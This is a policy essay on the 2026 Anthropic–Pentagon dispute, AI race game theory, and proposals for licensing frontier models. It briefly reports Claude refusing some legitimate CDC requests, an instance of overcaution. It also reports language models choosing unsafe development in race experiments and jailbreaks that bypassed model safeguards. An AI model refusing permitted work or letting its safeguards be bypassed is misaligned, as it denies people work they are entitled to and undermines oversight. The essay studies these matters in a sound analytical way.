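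He accepted that Anthropic might have no switch to turn Claude off. But the company shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon has to keep buying new versions because it cannot use systems "trapped in amber". On speech, he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson pointed out that "manipulate" ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she took it to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, the majority's reading lets the secretary tell Anthropic's replacement to agree to his demands or become a national security threat too. Kappler (2026), writing for a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, makes the same criticism in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*.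 Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements describe a narrower threat.

The two courts can both be right about the word "risk", since they were reading different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law before her. But they disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, because it offered Anthropic a way to avoid punishment that had nothing to do with its opinions. The form of the punishment supports Lin's view, because a buyer that only wanted different terms didn't need to forbid thousands of other companies to trade with Anthropic, or to announce the ban in a post about the company's "arrogance".

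On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

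The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law stands for now, but Lin's ruling has set aside the other designation. Michael said in October that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

### Danger, use and refusal

The Pentagon dispute and the June order involved different demands on Anthropic. In February the government told the company to supply a model for more purposes, and in June it told the company to stop supplying one because it might be too dangerous. A danger to the public can justify the June order, but it doesn't support the February demand, just as a state's right to forbid a chemical company to sell a poison doesn't give it a right to make the company supply it.

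Even if a capability is dangerous, the sovereignty argument supports the state's claim to use it only if the state depends on it and cannot get it elsewhere. That was not the case in February. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors, and OpenAI made a deal the same day. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon lost a product it valued and had to go to the trouble of replacing it.

The government's lawyers argued that a supplier that insists on two red lines today may add others once the military relies on it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government in May, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that if the Pentagon did not trust the model, it could stop doing business with the company. The government said this would not deal with contractors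 who build Claude into what they sell. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already let agencies keep out unwanted subcontractors.

Thayer's worry about a company controlling lawful military uses is more persuasive about training than about contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy, but a model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. This happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suspected malice. A refusal like that during a battle would be much worse than a dispute over contract wording.

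Every developer trains its models, however. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The concern is a reason for the Pentagon to test any model thoroughly before using it, as it already did with Claude, but not to single out the company that stated its limits in advance.

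It also matters that Anthropic was withholding help. Private control of force would mean a company using its models to break into foreign networks on its own account, or cutting off an army during an operation. States have good reason to forbid both. A company that declines to help with autonomous weapons exercises no force, and the army keeps every weapon it had before.

This distinction would matter less if one company held a capability that decided wars. Suppose a country was under attack, and a single developer had a model able to disable the enemy's air defences, with no rival within two years of it. The company's choice whether to supply the model would then determine whether the country could defend itself, and few governments would accept that. The sovereignty argument is strongest in this case. It weakens as the company's lead shrinks, because the state can usually buy from someone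 else when several companies are close together.

The state is accountable to voters in a way that companies are not, since voters can remove a president who fails to prevent an attack but have no vote on Anthropic's board. But officials can be held to account only for what voters, legislators and judges can find out. Much of what a military does with AI is secret, and governments are especially unlikely to disclose mass surveillance. Allowing "all lawful uses" also lets the government's own lawyers judge first what is lawful, in an area where Amodei thought the law was out of date.

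A supporter of the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should fill the gaps in surveillance law, and that nobody elected Amodei to do it. That is a good reason not to let a company write the rules for everyone, but it doesn't mean the company must help with the surveillance before Congress acts.

### Whether the argument supports public ownership

States already leave a great deal of military capability in private hands, but they insist on a say in who gets the weapons. Lockheed Martin, a shareholder-owned company, builds the F-35 fighter, and the US government decides which countries may buy it. The claim that no state can leave such a capability under private control is therefore too strong. Applied to AI, this precedent supports a state veto over the release or transfer of the most dangerous models, which is a much weaker power than ownership.

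A more serious case for public ownership rests on the limits of a veto. Officials can veto only what they know about, and a company decides what to show them and when. If a model is dangerous inside the laboratory, a veto on release comes too late. A state that owned the developer could see every training run, set the security around the weights, and stop work without having to persuade a company whose income depends on continuing. It would also have the models for its own use, which a veto cannot give it.

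Milder measures can provide most of these benefits. Inspectors with a legal right to enter a laboratory could monitor training without the state owning the company. Had Hegseth used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, as he threatened, the aim would have been to secure supply while leaving the company with its shareholders. State ownership adds the most where the commercial motive is itself the danger, because inspectors can enforce rules but cannot remove a company's incentive to hurry. But governments have their own reasons to hurry, above all fear of a foreign rival.

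State ownership would also remove a check on the government. In February a private company could refuse to take part in mass surveillance, and the public learned that the question had come up. Employees of a state laboratory could resign or leak, but their employer would be the same government that wanted the surveillance. Anyone who favours public ownership because AI is too powerful for a company has to explain why it would be safe for a government that also commands the police and the army to own it.

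### The comparison with nuclear technology

The usual precedent for public ownership is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress passed a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. It prohibited patents on atomic weapons and restricted information about making them from the moment anyone, in or out of government, wrote it down. Private firms still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for the government.

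The Act shows that a democracy can put a whole technology under public ownership and still use private skill. It also assigned the final say with care. Congress rejected an earlier bill that would have given the military a larger role. It required the president to approve weapons production at least once a year, and it set up its own joint committee to oversee the commission. Hegseth's claim to the final say over Claude came with no such checks.

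The comparison is poor in other respects. The government had built the atomic bomb with public money, so in 1946 it mostly kept what it already owned. Private investors paid for the leading AI companies, and a state that wanted them would have to buy or seize them. Fissionable material is also scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing anything from the building.

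Nuclear technology and AI differ even more in their civil uses. In 1946 nobody was selling nuclear electricity, so a state monopoly disrupted almost no one. Claude does office work and writes software for businesses across the economy. The skill that lets a model repair a program also helps it break into one, so a government cannot take over the military part of such a model and leave the rest with the company.

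The US government's monopoly on nuclear technology did not last. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, helped by spies inside the American project. In 1954 Congress, wanting a civil nuclear industry, changed the law to let private companies own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel as well. The government kept ownership of the weapons but moved to permits and inspection for everything else.

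## The case that competing companies cannot slow down alone

A company can believe that AI is developing too fast and still have good business reasons to keep going. If it slows down and its competitors don't, it loses customers and the world may be little safer. This gives the state a reason to step in, separate from the question of who should command military technology, because it could impose on all companies the slowdown that such companies want but cannot bring about alone.

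### Two companies and one market

Suppose companies A and B share a market worth $100 billion, and each decides once whether to race or to pace. If both pace, they split the market with no chance of disaster. If only one races, it takes $90 billion and leaves $10 billion to the other, but there is a 30% chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies. If both race, they split the market again, with a 40% chance of disaster. Each company's expected profit is its share of the market multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The table lists the expected profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

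| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 50, 50 | 7, 63 |
| **A races** | 63, 7 | 30, 30 |

If B paces, A makes 63 by racing and 50 by pacing. If B races, A makes 30 by racing and 7 by pacing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So they both race and make 30 each, although they would make 50 each if both paced. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both companies racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither would gain by changing its choice alone.

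A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company gains 13 by breaking it while the other keeps it. If the state bans racing and can enforce the ban, each company makes 50, which is 20 more than without the law. A company in this position can sincerely ask for regulation while racing as hard as it can.

A penalty can have the same effect if it is large enough. Suppose the state imposes a fine of 25 on any company that races. Racing then brings 38 if the rival paces and 5 if the rival races, which is less than the 50 and 7 from pacing, so both companies pace and neither pays the fine. A fine of 18 is less reliable. Pacing is then better if the rival paces (50 against 45), but racing is still better if the rival races (12 against 7), so each company paces only if it expects the other to. If the state catches only half of the companies that break the rule, it has to double the fine to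 get the same effect.

All this assumes that the companies choose once and at the same time, cannot sign an enforceable contract, care only about their own profits and agree about the risks. It also assumes that the state can tell who is racing and can reach every company that might, but it cannot reach foreign competitors.

The result depends most on the level of risk. If one company racing alone created a 50% chance of disaster instead of 30%, the expected value to it of racing against a pacing rival would be only 45. Each company would then do better to pace if its rival did, and both might slow down without a law.

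*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) first formalized this reasoning for AI. In its model, the value of finishing first leads developers to sacrifice safety. These developers decide only once, but real companies watch each other and adjust, which makes a large difference.

### The companies ask for a brake

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were describing their own position this way. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that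 a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

The letter urges the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). More than 1,300 people had signed by 4 August, when Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer's office announced his support in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

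Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on AI companies to slow down and, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*, proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

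Altman and Musk agreed the same day, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also gave his support. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, doubted that this was a turning point, because other forces were still pushing the industry to accelerate.

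The chiefs' endorsements were not binding on anyone. Sincere companies caught in a Prisoner's Dilemma would make such endorsements, but so could a company that only wanted to look responsible or to hold back smaller competitors. Seventeen days later, the chiefs' companies signed the White House Accord, which sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

### When companies would slow down without a law

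Amodei's call prompted the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) to ask, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. They model two companies that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A company's capability grows at the speed it chooses.

A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies face a shared hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard usually rises, and never falls, as that company moves further above the threshold. Companies that pace themselves advance at speed g, so they stay exactly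 at the threshold and take no risk.

Each company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. When both companies advance at full speed, each one's profit grows at rate α − β. The companies discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the companies start level with each other and with the threshold, each earning 1 per unit of time. If both pace forever, profits grow at g(α − β), and all future profits together are worth

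P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the companies may not survive to collect them. A constant hazard λ reduces the value of future profits exactly as extra discounting would, so racing is worth

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

When the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Both companies prefer pacing if P is at least as large as R, which means that the bottom of the first fraction is no larger than the bottom of the second. The discount rate cancels, leaving

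λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the risk the companies take on by racing, and the right side is the growth they give up by pacing. On the right, 1 − g is the speed they lose, and α − β is what that speed would have earned them if both companies had it.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, so the companies prefer pacing once the effective hazard reaches 0.5. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40. At an effective hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.34, so both companies would rather pace. At a constant hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 1/2.3, or about 0.43, so both would rather race, even though they would face a 26% chance of disaster in each unit of time. If faster safety research raised g to 0.8, the required hazard would drop to 0.2, and both would rather pace at a hazard of 0.3 too.

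These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for a real company. The model also assumes that everyone can see where the safety threshold is.

### Force, coordination or nothing

Two companies may both prefer pacing and still race, as in the payoff table. Fudenberg and Koh therefore ask which patterns of behaviour are equilibria separately from which ones the companies prefer, and they find two cutoffs.

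The lower cutoff is also (1 − g)(α − β), but it comes from a different argument. A company on the threshold can secure at least R by racing, whatever its rival does. If R is larger than P, either company will abandon an arrangement to pace.

Racing stops being stable when the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 in the example. A company with a small lead over a rival that never slows down can avoid the hazard by dropping back to the threshold's pace for a while, but it gives up growth worth (1 − g)α. It gets nothing back through β, because its rival has not slowed. If the hazard is greater than the value of the lost growth, the leader gains by slowing even though nobody joins it.

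| Region | Effective hazard in the example | How the companies behave | What the state has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only racing | Below 0.5 | They race, and both prefer to | Force them to slow, if the public's losses justify it |
| Both possible | 0.5 to 1.0 | They pace if each expects the other to, and otherwise race | Help them coordinate |
| Only pacing | Above 1.0 | Pacing is stable and endless racing is not | Nothing, if they start near the threshold |

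When racing is the only stable outcome, voluntary agreements are useless because neither company wants one. A state that wants the companies to slow down needs to impose a limit or penalty against both companies' wishes.

Where both racing and pacing are possible, the companies can hold each other to the safe pace, because each fears that speeding up would make the other race too. This weakens the simple case for intervention. In the payoff table, only an outside rule could get the companies to slow down, but companies that can watch and respond to each other may be able to do so without one.

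Companies still need some confidence that their rivals will respond before they slow down. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that slows to the threshold's pace and lets its rival catch up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, which is 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. By the same formulas, it gets about 0.370 if the rival then paces too, a gain of 7%. The leader should therefore try if it thinks the chance that the rival will respond is above about 17%. A government might provide that confidence by bringing the companies together, setting a common date and checking that each keeps to the agreement.

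Where the hazard is high enough that only pacing is stable, companies near the threshold don't need the state to slow them down. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because it would have to give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up, and the danger would continue during the wait. If a government holds off until everyone can see the danger, the companies may no longer have enough reason to stop.

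The chief executives say that they want to slow down but that companies must do it jointly, which best fits the middle region. If they are right about their own incentives, they need help coordinating more than they need punishment.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies can respond to each other's actions only if they know what the others are doing, but they often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model a delay between when a company develops a capability and when its rival sees it. During this delay, a company can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival cannot undo by racing later.

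In the middle region, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short. With the example's numbers, the formula allows a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. An agreement can survive much less secrecy when the companies are only slightly better off pacing than racing. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is.

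Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research group that tests AI models, follow development inside the companies. A legal duty to report internal progress would serve the same purpose. This duty would be one of the mildest measures a state could take, yet it might slow a race more than licensing finished products would. The government's voluntary framework does little here because it targets models close to release.

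### The losses that companies do not count

In the payoff table and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs each company only its profits. If A races while B paces, A accepts a 30% chance of losing $90 billion, an expected loss of $27 billion. If the same disaster would also do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, the public's expected loss is $3 trillion, and A has no reason to count it. Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people other than those who cause it.

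Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would slow down under a wider range of conditions if they took the public's losses into account. At some levels of risk, both companies are content to race although the public would be much better off if they slowed down. Better coordination cannot fix this, because companies that coordinate perfectly still pursue only their joint profits. The state has to impose a limit or make the companies pay for the harm they risk.

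Faster AI also gives the public benefits that companies cannot charge for, such as an earlier cure for a disease. Forcing companies to slow down is therefore justified only if a disaster is likely enough and bad enough to outweigh these benefits. A 25% chance of losing control of AI would easily outweigh them, but people could reasonably disagree about a chance of one in ten thousand.

### How people behave in a race

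Companies can keep each other to a safe pace only if they respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han studied how ordinary people respond. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did.

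The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, but the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and their willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, added later, differed from the other two, but the article is inconsistent about the direction.

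In the main analysis, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In a version without interactions between the factors, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent did. Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that players took more risks when they fell behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than their title suggests. The effect is clearest after rounds in which both players chose Safe, and it only just reaches statistical significance in one version of the analysis and misses it in another. They looked for both patterns after the registered predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm these results before anyone relies on them.

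The finding about opponents is consistent with the idea that racing spreads because each side responds to the other, and that restraint might spread the same way. But the game differs from the dilemma in the payoff table. Two players who both chose Unsafe earned 2 points each in that round, compared with 1 each if both chose Safe. Only a winner could suffer the setback, and no player could cause a disaster for anyone else.

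At the higher risks, two players who both raced could still expect far fewer points than two who both played safe. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. People nevertheless chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds across the three groups.

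That average comes from Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, who repeated the game with seven language models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17% of the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and GPT-5.4-nano in 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People differed from one another much more than the runs of any single model did. The researchers also ran races of three to five players with the two GPT models, and adding competitors had no consistent effect.

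These results depend heavily on the instructions. Describing the company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious raised a model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without following the race, so its choices are poor evidence of what a company would do.

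The two experiments offer evidence about how racing spreads, but neither included a regulator, a fine or a chance to make an agreement, so they don't show whether a government could stop it.

### How much a common rule would add

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the harm that might result from the companies' inability to coordinate. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI models more capable. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three stand to gain.

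Gan asks how large a cut in the total hazard a company would demand before accepting one more month of delay. Under a common rule that slows all three equally, a cut of 0.25% is enough. A racing company demands 8.3%, about 33 times as much. That figure has three parts:

- 0.25 points come from impatience, because the company prefers its profits sooner.
- 0.5 points arise because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates.
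- 7.5 points come from the contest, because a month's delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize.

The table gives the results for Gan's main case.

| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities | Months to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One company slows to the level of the full common rule | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | Differs by company | 57% |
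| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Full common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The companies still finish under the full common rule because their computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research.

One company slowing down alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the full rule would bring. Gan stresses the shortfall, but slowing alone still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. A company that gave weight to the public's losses would have a strong reason to slow down even if nobody followed. The claim that companies cannot slow down alone means only that they cannot do so without sacrificing their own expected profits.

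Gan's estimate of how much of the problem comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after companies count the full hazard of their own research. Removing it before closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it after closes only 39%, because each incentive makes the other stronger. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. A rule that makes companies pay for the risks they impose would do more where the contest matters less.

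The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two companies to 81% with four or five. This is awkward for a government that also wants a competitive market, and critics already complain that limits on AI protect the leading companies.

Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its research findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace the common rule sets. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

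The model predicts no slowdown under the White House Accord, because the companies remain free to choose their speed and gain as much from racing as before. The Accord's audits could still lead them to devote more of their computing power to safety. Gan tests the effect of such an increase by raising each company's share from 5% to 25%. The companies respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. The model does not cover how well the audits would work.

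The numbers are much less certain than their decimal places make them look. The 75% is a judgment taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capabilities, then set the strength of the contest high enough to produce that behaviour. The finding that the contest dominates therefore follows partly from this choice, as Gan acknowledges.

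If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no level of competition can reproduce the race Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, which should be lower than Gan's figure because the surveys don't assume full-speed development. But someone who thinks the risk is 5% even at full speed has little reason to rely on these results. Comparing one company's restraint with a rule for all companies is probably more useful than any single percentage.

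Companies that wanted such a rule might also be unable to write it themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A private agreement to slow research would go considerably further, so even companies that needed only to coordinate might need the government's permission.

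## The case for restriction only under published law

A government with the power to slow every AI company can also use that power against one it dislikes. Many people who want the US government to be able to stop dangerous models were therefore unhappy with how it stopped two of them in June 2026. They think officials should act only under published standards, give their reasons in writing, and defend the decision in court if the company objects.

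Amodei took this position just before the June order. On 10 June he called for "more serious and binding regulation" (Ojha, *The AI Kill Switch*). In an essay that month, he wrote that officials should be able to stop or discourage the release of a frontier model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

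Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thought the order had a plausible basis in export law, but he called the letter "standardless" and urged Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. His objection would apply even if the government won every lawsuit about the order, because officials can act lawfully and still leave a company with no idea what it should have done differently.

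### What the critics object to

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The right-leaning think tank thought even the administration did not know which safety practices it would accept.

The framework that officials finished in August did not solve this, because they kept it private. In October Conner was still asking who had access to it. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the executive order behind the framework also leaves open what happens if the 30 days run out before officials finish testing, or if they finish and disagree with the company.

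Officials have a good reason to keep some details secret, since companies could train models to pass a published hacking test. But an examination board can publish its syllabus and pass mark without publishing the questions. The government could likewise publish which models its rules cover, which abilities it tests and what happens to a model that fails, and classify only the tests.

The choice of "trusted partners" worries critics more. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the executive order sets no criteria for choosing them and no limit on how long they may have a model before everyone else, so the government and a few developers could in theory keep a model to themselves indefinitely. The essay compares this power to control of a chokepoint, a place others must pass through, which lets the holder reward allies and punish enemies. It notes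 that the law firm A&O Shearman was soon advising companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for selection.

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, imagines the government secretly making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. He argues that the public would have no way to find out in either case.

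The June order came without public reasons. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists three explanations then in circulation: the jailbreak, the quarrel with the Pentagon, and a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Without a written finding, other developers could not tell whether to fix flaws faster, avoid arguing with the Pentagon, or ask permission before signing foreign customers.

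Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or because of a grudge. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth had celebrated the order as proof that he was right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to restrict its own model, which suggests that they were worried about more than one company. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Published standards would also help honest officials show that they had treated both companies alike.

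Writers who want the state to do less make some of the same complaints. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the free-market R Street Institute argues that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American laboratories whenever someone reports a flaw. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, objects to officials and a handful of developers deciding together who gets a model next. A published standard appeals to people with these views mainly because it would keep the government out of most cases.

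Supporters of licensing, by contrast, worried that a bad example would discredit it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that private companies should not decide what risks society bears, but calls the June order "the worst version" of a licensing system because it had no agreed threshold and came when customers were already using the model.

### What a licensing law would contain

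Rasser (2026), of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, sets out a fairly complete design in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Under it, Congress would have to create both an agency able to judge a model and a separate legal power to act on that judgment. In June the government had some of the ability to judge models in CAISI, and it relied on export law for the power to act.

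Such a law must first define which models it covers, preferably by something a company can measure in advance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, uses 10^26 training operations, the same figure as the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule. That threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated as developers learn to achieve the same capability with less computation. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so an efficiently trained model could be as dangerous as its predecessors and still fall outside the law. A safer law would use computation only to decide who must submit a model, let officials raise or lower the threshold, and judge the model by what it can do.

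Rasser would have a government agency conduct a 30-day review before release and have private testers accredited by the agency check the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

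The hardest part to write is the result that blocks a release. Rasser proposes remedies that grow with the danger:

| What the testers find | What the agency may require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Release on conditions, to fewer users, with more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes them |
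| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and classified review |

This is much better than a choice between approval and a ban, but "moderate" and "high-risk" are vague, and regulations would have to define them precisely. A regulation might, for example, bar a model from general sale if testers working for 100 hours can get past its safeguards and make it complete more than two of fifty specified attacks. People would argue about those numbers, but they could do so before a particular company's product depended on them.

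In Rasser's design, the government has to prove its case, and an order lapses if the agency fails to justify it by the deadline. An agency therefore cannot keep a product off the market by doing nothing. The drawback is that a dangerous model may go back on sale because the agency was short of staff.

Emergencies need a faster procedure, and Rasser would allow 72 hours to check a credible and acute threat. If the agency then issued a temporary order, it would have to publish a written decision within 30 days, after independent testers had examined the evidence. The company could challenge the order in court.

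### A flaw found three days after launch

Suppose a company launches a model on 1 March after a 30-day review. On 4 March, researchers show that requests phrased in a certain way make it write working attacks on software that hospitals use.

Under a law like Rasser's, the agency has until 7 March to establish whether the claim is true. It can repeat the attack and compare the model's behaviour with the results of its earlier review. If the flaw is real, the agency might order the company to block such requests from everyone except verified security staff, while other customers keep using the model for everything else. The order states the evidence and the conditions for ending it. If the company fixes the problem by 15 March and testers confirm the fix, the restriction ends. Otherwise, the agency must publish its decision by 6 April or the order lapses.

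Under the June practice, the Commerce Department sends a letter as soon as it is persuaded to restrict a model. The letter covers every foreign person and every use of the model. The company can't check its users' nationality, so it switches the model off for everyone, including hospitals trying to repair their software. It then negotiates until officials are satisfied, without knowing exactly what they require.

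Under the lawful procedure, far fewer people lose access and the company knows what to fix. The procedure is not necessarily shorter, since an emergency review and a full temporary order could together take 33 days, while Anthropic had both its models back after 18.

The one real advantage of the June practice is speed. Officials got the models switched off within hours, and criminals could do a lot of damage in the three days that Rasser allows for checking. A law can also allow fast action. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue a provisional order without warning if the danger left no time for one, and justify it afterwards.

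If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have led to a patch and monitoring under Rasser's scheme. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be harder to use, because it requires a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's main defence, that rival models could find the same flaws, might not have qualified for the bill's exclusion for publicly available information, which applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic would have had to rely on a different clause, under which help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available".

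### The bills before Congress

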